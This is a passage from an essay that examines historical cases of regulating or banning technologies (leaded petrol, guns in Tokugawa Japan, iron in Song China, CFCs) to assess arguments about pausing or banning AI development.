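Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous, and the first warnings about adding it to petrol came before leaded petrol was sold. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service that leaded petrol might be "a serious menace to the public health", and he predicted that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, an assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. He proposed relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, then asked the chemical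 company DuPont about safety, Midgley replied that the question had received serious consideration but that nobody had collected any experimental data. Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923.

Heinberg's first premise describes this practice of waiting to see what a technology does. In this case, an official chose to wait even though a colleague had proposed a study.

GM paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. The first contract, in September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 GM had obtained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Soon afterwards the new Ethyl Corporation, through which GM and its partners sold the lead additive, obtained the right to approve them.

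Making the concentrated additive was far more dangerous than pumping the diluted fuel. Several workers had already died at plants in Dayton and at Deepwater, New Jersey, before a disaster at Standard Oil's Bayway works, also in New Jersey, made front pages. Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five of the 49 men in the lead plant there died and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. The Bureau of Mines published its findings the same week and called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Cecil Drinker, a professor of public health at Harvard, told the Bureau that its report was inadequate.

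### The suspension of May 1925

Ethyl stopped selling the product on 5 May 1925, about two weeks before a conference that Cumming had called in Washington. Rosner and Markowitz date the suspension to the end of the conference, but the expert committee that later studied the matter gave the date as 5 May. So the company acted under pressure from publicity and local bans before the conference met.

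No federal official could have ordered a halt to leaded petrol. At the conference on 20 May, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson pointed out that the law would have protected the public if petrol had been a food. His remarks appear in the proceedings that accompany Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*. He wanted Congress to give some branch of government the authority to investigate such substances, to prevent a repeat. He also said that between 11 and 15 people had died so far, depending on the count.

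The two sides disagreed most about who had the burden of proof. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that the development of motor fuels was essential to civilisation. Most public health officials thought it unfair to ban a useful product without strong evidence that it harmed the public. Henderson thought the manufacturers should have to show that it was harmless. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. Henderson had described the dilemma 55 years before Collingridge published his book.

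The conference endorsed the company's decision and asked Cumming to appoint a committee of seven experts to report by 1 January 1926, if possible.

### What the committee could and could not see

The committee's report to the U.S. Public Health Service (1926) describes a well-designed study. Some firms in Ohio had used leaded petrol since 1923 and still had supplies, so a team of government doctors could compare men who worked with it to men who did similar jobs without it. They examined 252 men in the autumn of 1925. As a check on their methods, they included factory workers from two plants where lead dust had already poisoned people. Only the doctor who took each man's work history knew which group the man was in.

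The team looked for symptoms, measured the lead in each man's faeces, and counted red blood cells with stippling, a speckled appearance that can indicate the body has absorbed lead. The table gives the results for faeces.

| Group | Men | Share with more than 0.3 mg of lead per gram of ash |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using unleaded petrol | 36 | 6% |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | 2% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, unleaded petrol | 21 | 6% |
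| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded petrol | 57 | 15% |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | 83% |

Leaded petrol made no visible difference to the drivers. The garage workers who handled it excreted more lead than those who didn't, and the men with the heaviest exposure excreted the most. The blood counts showed the same pattern, though the comparison group of garage workers had only 21 men. But nobody who worked with leaded petrol had clear symptoms of poisoning. The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting it, provided that its sale and use were regulated, and sales resumed in 1926.

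Half the men had been exposed for about two years or less, and the committee wrote that its finding held only for a period that long. It warned that widespread use might create very different conditions, and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause chronic disease in susceptible people. It said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it.

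The team studied only adult men, so it could learn nothing about children. It also could not examine people who had lived for years beside roads where nearly every car burned leaded fuel, because no such roads existed yet. No test for lead in blood was available, according to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*. The committee wrote that the stippling suggested "a beginning storage of lead", but did not know whether such a small amount was harmful. *Tetraethyllead* is therefore wrong to claim that nobody at the time understood stippling as a warning sign.

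The committee had little evidence on the general public's exposure except a test in Ethyl's own laboratory. A company chemist had found that 70 percent of the lead in the fuel seemed to stay inside the engine. One committee member used that figure to make what he called a "very tentative" estimate of the lead in street air. Kovarik writes that independent scientists who measured street air in the 1960s found far higher concentrations.

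### Who paid for research afterwards

The government did not continue the study. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, argued that because the committee had found no immediate danger, the industry should pay for further work, under Public Health Service supervision. He was also a professor at the University of Cincinnati and ran a laboratory there named after Kettering. For about forty years he and his associates produced most of the research on the subject. Kehoe taught that the body naturally contains lead and can excrete it, and that lead does no harm below a threshold, which he set at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children.

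In 1959 the industry wanted to put more lead in petrol, and the Surgeon General appointed another committee. The contents list of the U.S. Public Health Service report (1959) includes technical data supplied by Ethyl and an industry memorandum on health effects.

Collingridge assumed that people learn about a technology's harms as they use it. About 90 percent of American petrol contained lead from 1930 until the mid-1970s, but for most of that time people learned very little about how the lead affected their health, because the only people paid to study its effects worked for the company that made the additive.

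Two outsiders changed this. The geochemist Clair Patterson was trying to calculate the age of the earth from the lead in meteorites, and found that lead from everyday life contaminated all his samples. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. In the 1970s Herbert Needleman and his colleagues measured lead in milk teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren. Children with more lead did worse on every measure of school performance, even after the researchers allowed for social class and other differences. The 1926 committee had suggested that such less obvious harm might exist, but its methods could not have detected it.

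### The phase-out

The United States began removing lead from petrol partly to protect catalytic converters. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel by 90 percent. GM favoured the catalytic converter, an exhaust device with platinum surfaces that lead would ruin. GM had introduced leaded petrol, but it had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it no longer profited from the fuel and now had a commercial reason to want the lead removed.

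In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce lead in steps. Ethyl sued, and in 1974 a panel of judges threw out the rules as "arbitrary and capricious". The full appeals court reversed that decision in 1976, accepting the argument for precaution that Henderson had lost in 1925. It held that the Clean Air Act allowed the agency to act without proof of actual harm.

The average gallon of petrol contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973. The limit fell to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and to 0.1 grams in January 1986. A ban on the small amount of leaded petrol still sold for road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996, but aircraft, racing cars, farm machinery and boats could still use it. The average blood lead level of American children under six fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. The United States also banned lead in household paint in 1978,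 so removing lead from petrol was not the only cause of the fall, but Kovarik reports similar declines in many other countries as they removed lead from fuel.

The official threshold for lead poisoning in children fell over the same period, from the 40 micrograms set by the Surgeon General in 1972 to 10 by the early 1990s. By the later standard, the average young child of the mid-1970s had lead poisoning. This helps explain why earlier investigators, who were looking for obvious illness, had found so little.

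The European Union banned most leaded petrol in 2000, and 25 African countries agreed to a plan to phase it out in 2001. Algeria, the last country where filling stations sold leaded petrol for ordinary cars, stopped in July 2021, almost a century after the discovery in Dayton.

### A pause without the evidence

This history contradicts the strong version of the maturity argument. Leaded petrol had all the signs of a mature technology, including established producers, dedicated refineries and pumps, and tens of millions of dependent users, but governments still removed it.

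It supports the weak version better. Americans had bought about 300 million gallons before the suspension of 1925, and the local bans show that a city or state could still forbid the product without much trouble. Fifty years later the industry was using about 200,000 tons of lead a year, and the phase-out took 23 years and a long court case. Even so, the World Bank estimated in 1996 that removing lead would save more than ten times as much in health care as the switch would cost. Entrenchment slowed the change, but the main consequence of waiting was the harm to two generations of children.

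The cost of a ban in 1925 would have depended on what motorists could have used instead. Midgley told chemists that year that tetraethyl lead was the only material available to reduce knocking, but Kovarik shows that he knew otherwise. Midgley had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene reduced knocking, and some two dozen industrial countries were already using alcohol blends. Rosner and Markowitz, by contrast, wrote in 1989 that the additive had allowed the car to develop essentially as we know it. The company letters Kovarik cites are strong evidence of what GM knew, but weaker evidence that refiners could have supplied the whole country with alcohol blends at a similar price. A ban can also push users towards a substitute with its own harms, such as benzene, which causes leukaemia.

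The case is better described as a badly designed pause than as a loss of control. The suspension lasted at least eight months, longer than the six-month minimum in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. Its end depended on a report that was due within months, and the committee knew that a harm that takes years to develop could not have appeared by then. Nobody had specified what the evidence would have to show before sales resumed. Once they resumed, nobody had the duty, the budget and the legal power to stop them again if later evidence showed harm. Proposals to pause AI development that set no condition for resuming it have the same gap. A condition such as scientific consensus on safety would close this gap only if the people who judge the evidence are independent of the AI companies.

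### Could America have stopped the car?

Heinberg claims, in an essay that Resilience republished, that better public transport could have stopped the car. If so, Americans had only a short time to try it. American factories made 3,723 cars in 1899 and about 450,000 in 1914, according to figures that Rosner and Markowitz reproduce. In 1925 Howard told a government conference that civilisation depended on motors, and most of the people there accepted the point.

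His proposed method is also doubtful. American cities already had large electric tram networks when the car arrived, and people bought cars anyway. Better service and lower fares might have kept more passengers, and zoning or fuel taxes might have kept towns compact. But Switzerland and Japan, which have some of the best public transport in the world, still have many cars. This suggests that early investment in trains and buses could have reduced how much Americans drive, perhaps by a lot, without stopping the spread of cars. The saving of 40,000 lives a year is an upper limit, since trams, buses and lorries also kill people.

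Heinberg leaves out that driving became much safer per mile while the car remained dominant. In 1921 about 24 people died on American roads for every 100 million vehicle miles travelled. By 1966 the figure was about 5.5, and by the mid-2010s it was about 1.1, though it has risen a little since. Annual deaths have fallen far less, from about 51,000 in 1966 to about 40,000 in recent years, because Americans drive so much more than they used to.

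The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars, and the first standards required seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash. By then the car was a mature technology. At the 1966 death rate per mile, today's driving would kill roughly 175,000 people a year, about 135,000 more than it does. The law was only one cause of the improvement. The death rate had already fallen by more than three-quarters in the 45 years before it passed, and the average fall was a little over 3 percent a year both before and after. Better roads, faster ambulances, laws against drunk driving and state laws requiring people to wear seat belts also contributed.

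The law looks more effective over a shorter period. The death rate rose from about 4.9 in 1961 to 5.5 in 1966, then began falling again once the new standards arrived, although lower speed limits after the 1973 oil crisis also helped. The easy improvements, such as traffic lights and driving licences, may have run out by 1960, in which case the earlier decline would not have continued without new rules. The law probably deserves a substantial part of the credit, but national totals can't show how much.

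Late regulation therefore made the car much safer without making Americans less dependent on it. Phasing out lead likewise changed the fuel but left people driving. Both cases suggest that late regulation could make widely used AI systems safer, but probably wouldn't remove them, which is what Heinberg wants.

### How typical is late action?

Leaded petrol is a notorious case and may not be typical. The largest attempt to collect similar histories comes from the European Environment Agency, an EU body that advises on environmental policy. Its first volume, *Late lessons from early warnings*, came out in 2001 and covered 14 well-known hazards. In *Twelve late lessons*, the volume's editors say they asked each author to date the first credible warning and describe what regulators did about it. The first reports of injuries from radiation date from 1896, for example, and the first credible warning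 about asbestos from 1898. The authors were also supposed to judge decisions by the standards of the time, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

The second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added leaded petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, the pesticide DDT and other cases. Its editor chose the topics with an editorial team, an advisory board, members of the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. The agency approached only authors who had already studied their case extensively, and other experts reviewed the chapters. The resulting histories are well informed, but someone who has spent years documenting a hazard is unlikely to be the first to conclude that people exaggerated it.

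The agency's editors call most of their cases "false negatives", in which a warning existed and nobody acted to prevent the harm. In the 2013 volume's nine false negatives involving health hazards, they found more than enough evidence to have acted much earlier, and companies that were slow or obstructive. Leaded petrol closely fits this description.

These volumes cannot show how often early warnings are right, because the agency's editors chose most of the historical cases after the harm had become known. Anyone who studies only warnings that came true will find that people should have listened. To learn how much weight a new warning deserves, a researcher would have to list all the credible warnings made in, say, 1925 and follow each one, including those since forgotten because nothing happened. The editors partly recognised this problem and, for the 2001 volume, looked for cases in which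 precautions had proved unnecessary, but they found none they thought strong enough to include.

In the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms, and accepted only four as such. About a third of the 88 had evidence of a real risk, and in another third "the jury is still out", according to Dialogue Earth. The agency's editors concluded that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings.

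That conclusion is stronger than the counts allow. According to a critical account on Cambridge Network, Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken preventive action and they had high confidence that the risk was low. A scare that frightened the public for years without leading to a law would not count. The undecided cases matter even more. Four false alarms out of 88 cases is about 5 percent, but the share would rise to about 37 percent if all of the roughly 29 undecided risks turned out to be harmless.

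The four accepted cases also provide little evidence about restricting technology, because only two of them, the sweetener saccharin and the irradiation of food, involved limits on a product or process. In the other two, American farmers planted too much maize in 1971 because they expected a blight to destroy much of the crop, and the US government vaccinated people in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

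The review weakens one common objection to precaution. Critics had cited these 88 cases as examples of needless alarm, so the list is likely to contain an unusually high share of false alarms. Even so, the critics were wrong about the risk in about a third of the cases.

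## Three precedents for a ban: guns in Japan, coal in Song China and CFCs

Heinberg wanted AI stopped altogether, and in an essay republished by Resilience, he named three precedents: guns in Tokugawa Japan, coal in medieval China, and CFCs, a family of chemicals that damages the ozone layer. Even one real precedent would show that people can give up a useful technology. The ban on CFCs did happen, but historians have found that Japan never gave up guns, and studies of the Chinese iron industry contain no evidence that anyone shut it down on purpose.

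### Guns in Japan

The story that Japan gave up the gun comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), a book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979) summarises it. In 1543 Portuguese sailors brought the first firearms the Japanese had seen, and a nobleman bought them. Japan was fighting civil wars, and its smiths were soon making good matchlocks, guns fired by a burning cord. By 1575 one army could bring 10,000 gunners to a battle, and twenty years later the Japanese could land 40,000 in Korea. Perrin thought that by then Japan had more and better guns, and better marksmen, than any European nation.

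In his account, Japan's rulers turned against the gun from 1603. Samurai spent years learning to fight with the sword, spear and bow, and they resented peasants who could kill them with a gun after a little training. The government monopolized gun-making and permitted very little of it, and people gradually stopped using guns. After Commodore Perry arrived with American warships in 1853, the rulers saw that they could not defend the country with medieval weapons, and Japan rearmed.

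If this story were true, it would refute the strong version of the maturity argument, because a gun industry that could equip 40,000 men was clearly mature. But Kirkus Reviews (1979) noted that even in Perrin's telling, the Japanese abandoned guns without their "ever being officially proscribed". Heinberg's claim that the Tokugawa banned most guns therefore goes further than Perrin's account.

Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's milder claim too. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) collects their findings, which rest on records that the domains (local lords' territories) kept of the guns in their villages.

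| Place | Guns held by villagers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Main parts of Kumamoto domain | 1,630 in 1634 | 2,173 in 1641 |
| Matsumoto domain | More than 1,000 in 1687 | 200 held by the domain's warriors |
| Villages on Shiiba mountain (955 households) | 436 in 1745 | 586 in 1836 |
| Mibu domain | 158 authorised guns in 1863 | 80 that the lord had to keep ready for war in 1633 |

Shiiba mountain had nearly one gun for every two households a century after the Japanese had supposedly given guns up. One estimate puts 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation nationwide during the Tokugawa period, but it is based on the number of samurai, so it may be much too low. The American historian David Howell, one of the few Western scholars whom Enomoto credits with refuting Perrin, studied villages around the capital, Edo (now Tokyo). He found that for most of the period people there thought of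 guns as farm tools, which they used to scare or kill the deer and boar that ate their crops. They came to see guns plainly as weapons only from the 1840s, when armed gangs troubled the countryside.

The authorities did restrict guns, though not in the way Perrin described. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord who unified the country, issued an order whose first article required villagers to surrender their swords, bows, spears and guns. The next article mentioned only swords. In practice his officials cared mostly about who carried a sword, since swords marked a warrior's rank, and they allowed some villagers to keep guns for killing pests.

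The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled from 1603 to 1867, limited who could make guns and required gunsmiths to get approval before selling them. Its strictest rules covered how people used guns. An ordinance of 1610 forbade villagers to fight over land or water with bows, spears or guns, on pain of death for everyone in a village that disobeyed. Villages kept track of their own guns and reported repairs and replacements to the domain. One village refused to renew a man's permission because it judged him selfish, and gave his gun to someone it trusted more.

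The shogunate did not want to abolish guns, even after the largest rebellion of the period. In 1637 about 14,000 villagers rose against their lords in the Amakusa uprising and fought government troops with firearms. The lord of Karatsu afterwards confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his territory. The central government removed him for failing to prevent the revolt, and the successor it appointed gave the guns back in 1639.

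Heinberg is probably right that few people in Tokugawa Japan died of gunshots. A magistrate's office in Edo recorded 300 deaths and injuries in the second half of the seventeenth century, and blades seem to have caused about 250 of them. Historians also describe an informal understanding between lords and villagers not to shoot at each other, so protesters who brought guns fired them only as signals. These practices suggest that a government can greatly reduce the harm from a common technology by regulating its use while letting people keep it, an approach Heinberg thought would not work for AI.

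Peace explains much of the rest. After 1638 Japan had no serious war, at home or abroad, for more than two centuries. *Guns as Status Symbols*, a text from Japan's ministry for land and tourism (MLIT), attributes the decline of the gun to falling demand for weapons and the shogunate's harsh limits on making or owning guns without permission. The gunsmiths of Sakai, one of the main centres, made 3,883 guns in 1653 but no more than about 500 a year by 1700. The Japanese had known about flintlocks, which need no burning cord, since 1643, but did not adopt them because no enemy was using them. The shogunate could keep this up because its laws constrained the lords and it had closed the country to most foreigners. For this reason, Watt doubted that Perrin had shown that technology in general can be controlled. Japan started improving its guns again when rivals appeared.

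An essay from the Nippon Foundation defends Perrin, saying that Japanese firearms specialists dismissed him over a few minor errors of fact. The village records are a more serious objection, because they contradict his main claim. Part of his case survives, though, because a government did limit the production of a mature weapon and keep it out of most quarrels for about two hundred years. This counts a little against the strong version of the argument that a technology must be regulated before it matures. The precedent is weaker evidence about AI, since the companies and states that develop AI have rivals now.

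Japan did later disarm its civilians. In 1945 the occupying Allied forces ordered the government to collect the population's weapons, over the objections of Japanese officials. By the end of March 1946 the government had collected 395,891 rifles, 384,212 hunting rifles, 11,916 handguns and nearly 900,000 swords. Troops inspected homes in some places, and the police helped to spread a rumour that the Americans had special detectors. An ordinance of June 1946 then prohibited most private weapons, and Japan kept the prohibition after it regained independence. Enomoto concludes that Japan's strict gun laws come from this programme, not from the samurai. The programme is a better example than Perrin's of authorities removing a mature technology from daily life, but the Allies had just won a war when they began it, and they still allowed licensed hunting guns.

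### Iron and coal in Song China

Heinberg wrote that Chinese leaders shut down "a nascent industrial revolution" a thousand years ago because hereditary aristocrats feared losing power to industrialists. For this to be a precedent, China must have had a large coal-based industry, and someone in authority must have decided to end it.

The industry was real, although nobody knows how large it was. The best-known estimate comes from *A Revolution in the Chinese Iron and Coal Industries* (1962), by the historian Robert Hartwell, which covers the Northern Song dynasty, from 960 until invaders from Manchuria, the Jurchen, conquered northern China in 1126. Hartwell had no production figures, only two sets of tax receipts from about 1078. Earlier scholars had taken such receipts for the whole output. He noticed that the two sets disagreed widely from region to region. One region in the south, for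 instance, paid about a third of a ton in one tax and over 203 tons in the other. He concluded that one tax fell on works the state regulated and the other on private ones, so the two should be added together. He also concluded that each took a tenth of the iron, so he multiplied the receipts by ten:

regulated works: 35,638 tons, plus 2,166 tons for places with missing figures = 37,804 tons

private works: 36,787 tons

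total: 74,591 tons

The sources therefore record only about 7,200 tons of iron, and the rest of the estimate depends on the multiplication. Hartwell had some evidence for the multiplication. In 1084 officials expected 2,340 tons from the mines and smelters of one prefecture, Xuzhou. Its 1078 receipts were 206 tons, a little under a tenth of that. He added that untaxed iron, such as that from smelters attached to mints and shipyards, might equal the taxed amount.

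Hartwell later raised his estimate to 125,000 tons. Wagner (2001), in *Blast Furnaces in Song–Yuan China*, considers that number quite credible, since it comes to only 1.2 kilograms per person, but he agrees with the Japanese historian Yoshida Mitsukuni that Hartwell's method is seriously flawed and the calculation unreliable. Asia for Educators' *Song Dynasty China*, a Columbia University teaching page, gives 125,000 tons for 1078 without qualification and calls it a sixfold increase since 800.

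The evidence that ironworkers burned coal is better. Wood had become scarce in the north, and Wagner quotes a poem by the official Su Shi about the discovery of coal near Xuzhou in January 1079. The poem describes a furnace so vividly that Su had probably stood beside one. Iron objects of the period often contain a lot of sulphur, which coal would have added. Radiocarbon dating gives even clearer evidence. Cast iron contains carbon from its fuel, and coal is so old that it has lost all its radioactive carbon, so iron made with coal appears far older than it is. Three objects from the Song and the following Yuan dynasty gave ages between 11,500 and 13,900 years. Two Chinese researchers calculated from this that the fuel was about 70% coal and 30% charcoal, though ironworkers may have burned some of the coal in a second furnace to remelt the iron.

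Whether this was the start of an industrial revolution is a matter of judgment. Hartwell, in *Markets, Technology, and the Structure of Enterprise*, compared the changes in China's economy between about 750 and 1100 with those in Europe from the Crusades to the eve of the French Revolution. By that comparison, China had reached the point from which Europe industrialised, but this does not mean that China had begun to industrialise.

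None of this research describes a decision to shut the industry down, and much of the evidence points against one. The state was the iron industry's main customer because it needed iron for weapons, armour and coins. In 1084, when the officials in Hartwell's account were counting on 2,340 tons from Xuzhou, the state was trying to get more. In Su's poem, somebody had been looking for coal, and Su celebrated the find because it would spare the forests and make better swords. The aristocrats are also hard to identify. By the eleventh century, officials chosen largely by examination ran the government, and the great hereditary clans of earlier dynasties had lost most of their power.

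A more moderate claim has scholarly support. In *The Pursuit of Power* (1982), the historian William McNeill argued that Chinese officials distrusted private wealth and used taxes, monopolies and price controls to keep merchants and ironmasters subordinate. Heinberg may have had something like this in mind. But the officials McNeill described still wanted iron, and they wanted to control the people who grew rich from it.

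Invasion explains the decline more simply. Wagner reports that two neighbouring northern prefectures, Cizhou and Xingzhou, supplied more than 75 percent of the iron delivered to the state under quota in 1078. The Song lost these ironworks when the Jurchen took northern China in 1127. Samurai Archives, a wiki, cites a textbook as saying that iron production then fell dramatically. This is weak evidence for the size of the fall, because Hartwell's estimate for 1078 is doubtful and comparable records for the following decades are scarce. The new rulers did not reject iron-making. Archaeologists have found a twelfth-century mine in the Jurchen homeland, in what is now Heilongjiang, with housing for about 1,000 workers and more than 50 smelting sites around it.

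The Song case doesn't belong on a list of technologies that leaders chose to stop unless somebody produces an edict or another record of a deliberate shutdown. An industry can shrink because an army has captured it, but that isn't a precedent for a ban by a government that remains in power.

### CFCs before anyone knew the danger

In 1928 General Motors wanted a safer fluid for its Frigidaire refrigerators. Home refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people. Thomas Midgley, who had discovered the lead additive for petrol, led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which do not burn and are hardly poisonous. DuPont sold them as Freon from the early 1930s, and manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronic circuit boards. By 1974 the world was making roughly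 800,000 tonnes a year of the two most common kinds.

Leaded gasoline had a credible critic before it went on sale, but CFCs had none for more than forty years, because nobody was looking where the harm took place. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock reported that he had found a CFC in the air over the Atlantic, far from any factory, and wrote that its presence was no conceivable hazard. He meant that the amounts were tiny and the gas hardly reacted with anything. This was a clear example of Collingridge's information problem. A cautious government in 1930 would have had no reason to restrict CFCs, and restricting them anyway would have left the poisonous gases they replaced in people's kitchens.

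Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what finally happened to a gas that reacts with nothing. They published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so over the years they drift up into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. There the ultraviolet light splits chlorine atoms off the CFC molecules, and the chlorine (Cl) attacks ozone (O₃):

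Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. More ultraviolet light would then reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, so the damage would continue for decades after production stopped.

The warning was a prediction from chemistry, since nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. DuPont promised in 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, and argued that no such evidence existed. American shoppers began to avoid spray cans anyway. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans, cutting the country's CFC use by about half within four years of the warning. Manufacturers switched to other gases and to pumps, which were cheap. Canada, Sweden and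 Norway also restricted spray cans, but the European Community agreed only to modest cuts. Other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was almost back to its 1974 level.

### The Montreal Protocol

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay fell every spring to about two-thirds of its former level. Molina and Rowland's theory had not predicted a loss so large or sudden. The ozone hole alarmed the public, but scientists still disagreed about its cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. That month, research aircraft were still collecting the measurements over Antarctica that would show chlorine was responsible. The governments therefore acted on a good theory without waiting for proof that it explained the hole.

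The treaty they signed was modest, and they tightened it as the evidence improved.

| Meeting | CFC limits for richer countries | CFC limits for poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve production and use by the end of the 1990s | The same cuts, ten years later |
| London, 1990 | End production by 2000 | End production by 2010, with payments towards the cost |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End production by 1996 | 2010 |

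Collingridge would have liked the protocol's design, which required a panel of experts to review the science at least every four years and let member countries vote to speed up the cuts without another round of ratification. The American suspension of leaded petrol in 1925 included neither provision.

The substitutes came about partly because of regulation. DuPont had given up most of its research on alternatives around 1980, when new restrictions looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. Chemical companies then developed related compounds that do less damage to ozone or none. Electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards with water, or solder them in ways that needed no cleaning. Before the treaty, industry groups had warned that the change would be expensive and disruptive, but it was cheaper than they expected. So CFCs were probably easier to ban in 1990 than in 1974, even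 though more people were using them. The weak version of the maturity argument leaves out the possibility that a technology can become easier to ban even as its use grows.

Few companies made CFCs, which also helped. DuPont alone produced about a quarter of the world's supply. Inspectors could watch factories and shipments instead of having to find the hundreds of millions of refrigerators that contained the gas. The protocol limited production and trade but let people keep the appliances they had. The producers came to see some advantage in a ban. Once the United States seemed likely to restrict CFCs whatever other countries did, American firms preferred a treaty that also bound their European competitors. A company with a good substitute could also expect to sell it at a higher price. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

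The treaty barred members from buying CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later from buying products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Each country that joined reduced the market left for those outside, which gave them more reason to join. This is the process in Arthur's model of lock-in, except that here it favoured the ban.

China and India stayed out of the protocol, despite the penalties, until the London meeting set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching from CFCs. Both had large populations without refrigerators, and neither saw a reason to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since paid out more than $4 billion, and every UN member has ratified the protocol.

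Someone did cheat on the CFC ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell again after the reports came out. Scientists discovered the cheating because monitoring stations hundreds of miles downwind detected the gas.

According to the UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica, provided countries keep to the rules. Although the treaty came late, CFC production had largely ended in the richer countries nine years after it, but the damage already done will take most of a century to repair. Some of the substitutes are also powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed, in an amendment signed at Kigali, to reduce those too.

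Governments banned CFCs after they had been in use for more than half a century. By then CFCs had established producers and dedicated equipment, and were used in most of the world's richer homes. Unlike the American electricity industry, the CFC industry had not been weakened by war or technical failure beforehand. The CFC ban is therefore the clearest evidence so far against the strong version of the argument that a technology must be regulated before it matures.

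The CFC ban is much weaker support for the ban that Heinberg wanted. People gave up one family of chemicals and kept refrigeration. A ban on superintelligence would resemble this if ordinary AI systems could provide most of the same benefits, as Aguirre and Miotti believe. A ban on all AI would leave many users with no substitute except ordinary software and human labour. Governments' motives also differ. American officials calculated in 1987 that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, because the value of the skin cancers avoided far exceeded the cost. A government that accepts Yudkowsky's prediction could reason the same way about superintelligence, since no country gains from a system that kills its own people, but a government that expects to control such a system will see a ban as giving up a source of power.

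### Lists of technologies held back

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected other cases in which people had strong reasons to develop something but held back, which it calls "resisted technological temptations". Its founder, Katja Grace, lists several in her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), including human cloning, geoengineering (deliberate interference with the climate), nuclear power and some kinds of medical research. American regulators, for example, blocked human trials of vaccines against one group of streptococcus bacteria for about thirty years. *Paths Untaken*, published the same year by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, similarly argues that people who think technology is unstoppable underestimate how common restraint has been.

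*Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a much broader list of regulated activities. It includes uranium enrichment, new drugs, housing construction, childcare, television, accounting and hairdressing, which requires a licensing exam in every American state. Yudkowsky and Soares think many of these rules do more harm than good, and they blame drug regulation for deaths and zoning for high rents. They conclude that people are plainly able to impede progress, but that in the case of AI they lack an understanding of the danger.

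These lists are a good answer to the claim that technology always advances, because a few true counterexamples are enough to refute it. But they are a poor guide to how often restraint works, because, like the European Environment Agency's collection of early warnings, they leave out most of the cases that went the other way. Failures are easy to find. In 1139 a church council forbade Christians to use crossbows against one another, but armies went on using them. Europeans also objected to firearms, and Kirkus Reviews notes that their protests failed.

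The bias can also run in the other direction. If people abandon an idea early enough, there may be no company, product or archive for a historian to find, so the lists may omit the most complete successes. This is a reasonable point in favour of Maas's view, though nobody can count cases that left no trace.

Such a list also depends on what its compiler counts as restraint. Licensing hairdressers makes the trade slower and more expensive to enter, but no state was trying to end hairdressing. Nuclear power grew slowly partly because of regulation and partly because reactors cost so much, and a list can't easily separate the two. Perrin counted a fall in demand as a decision, and Heinberg did the same with what was probably a military conquest. Some restraint is also temporary. Japanese guns might have belonged on a list drawn up in 1850, but could not have by 1870.

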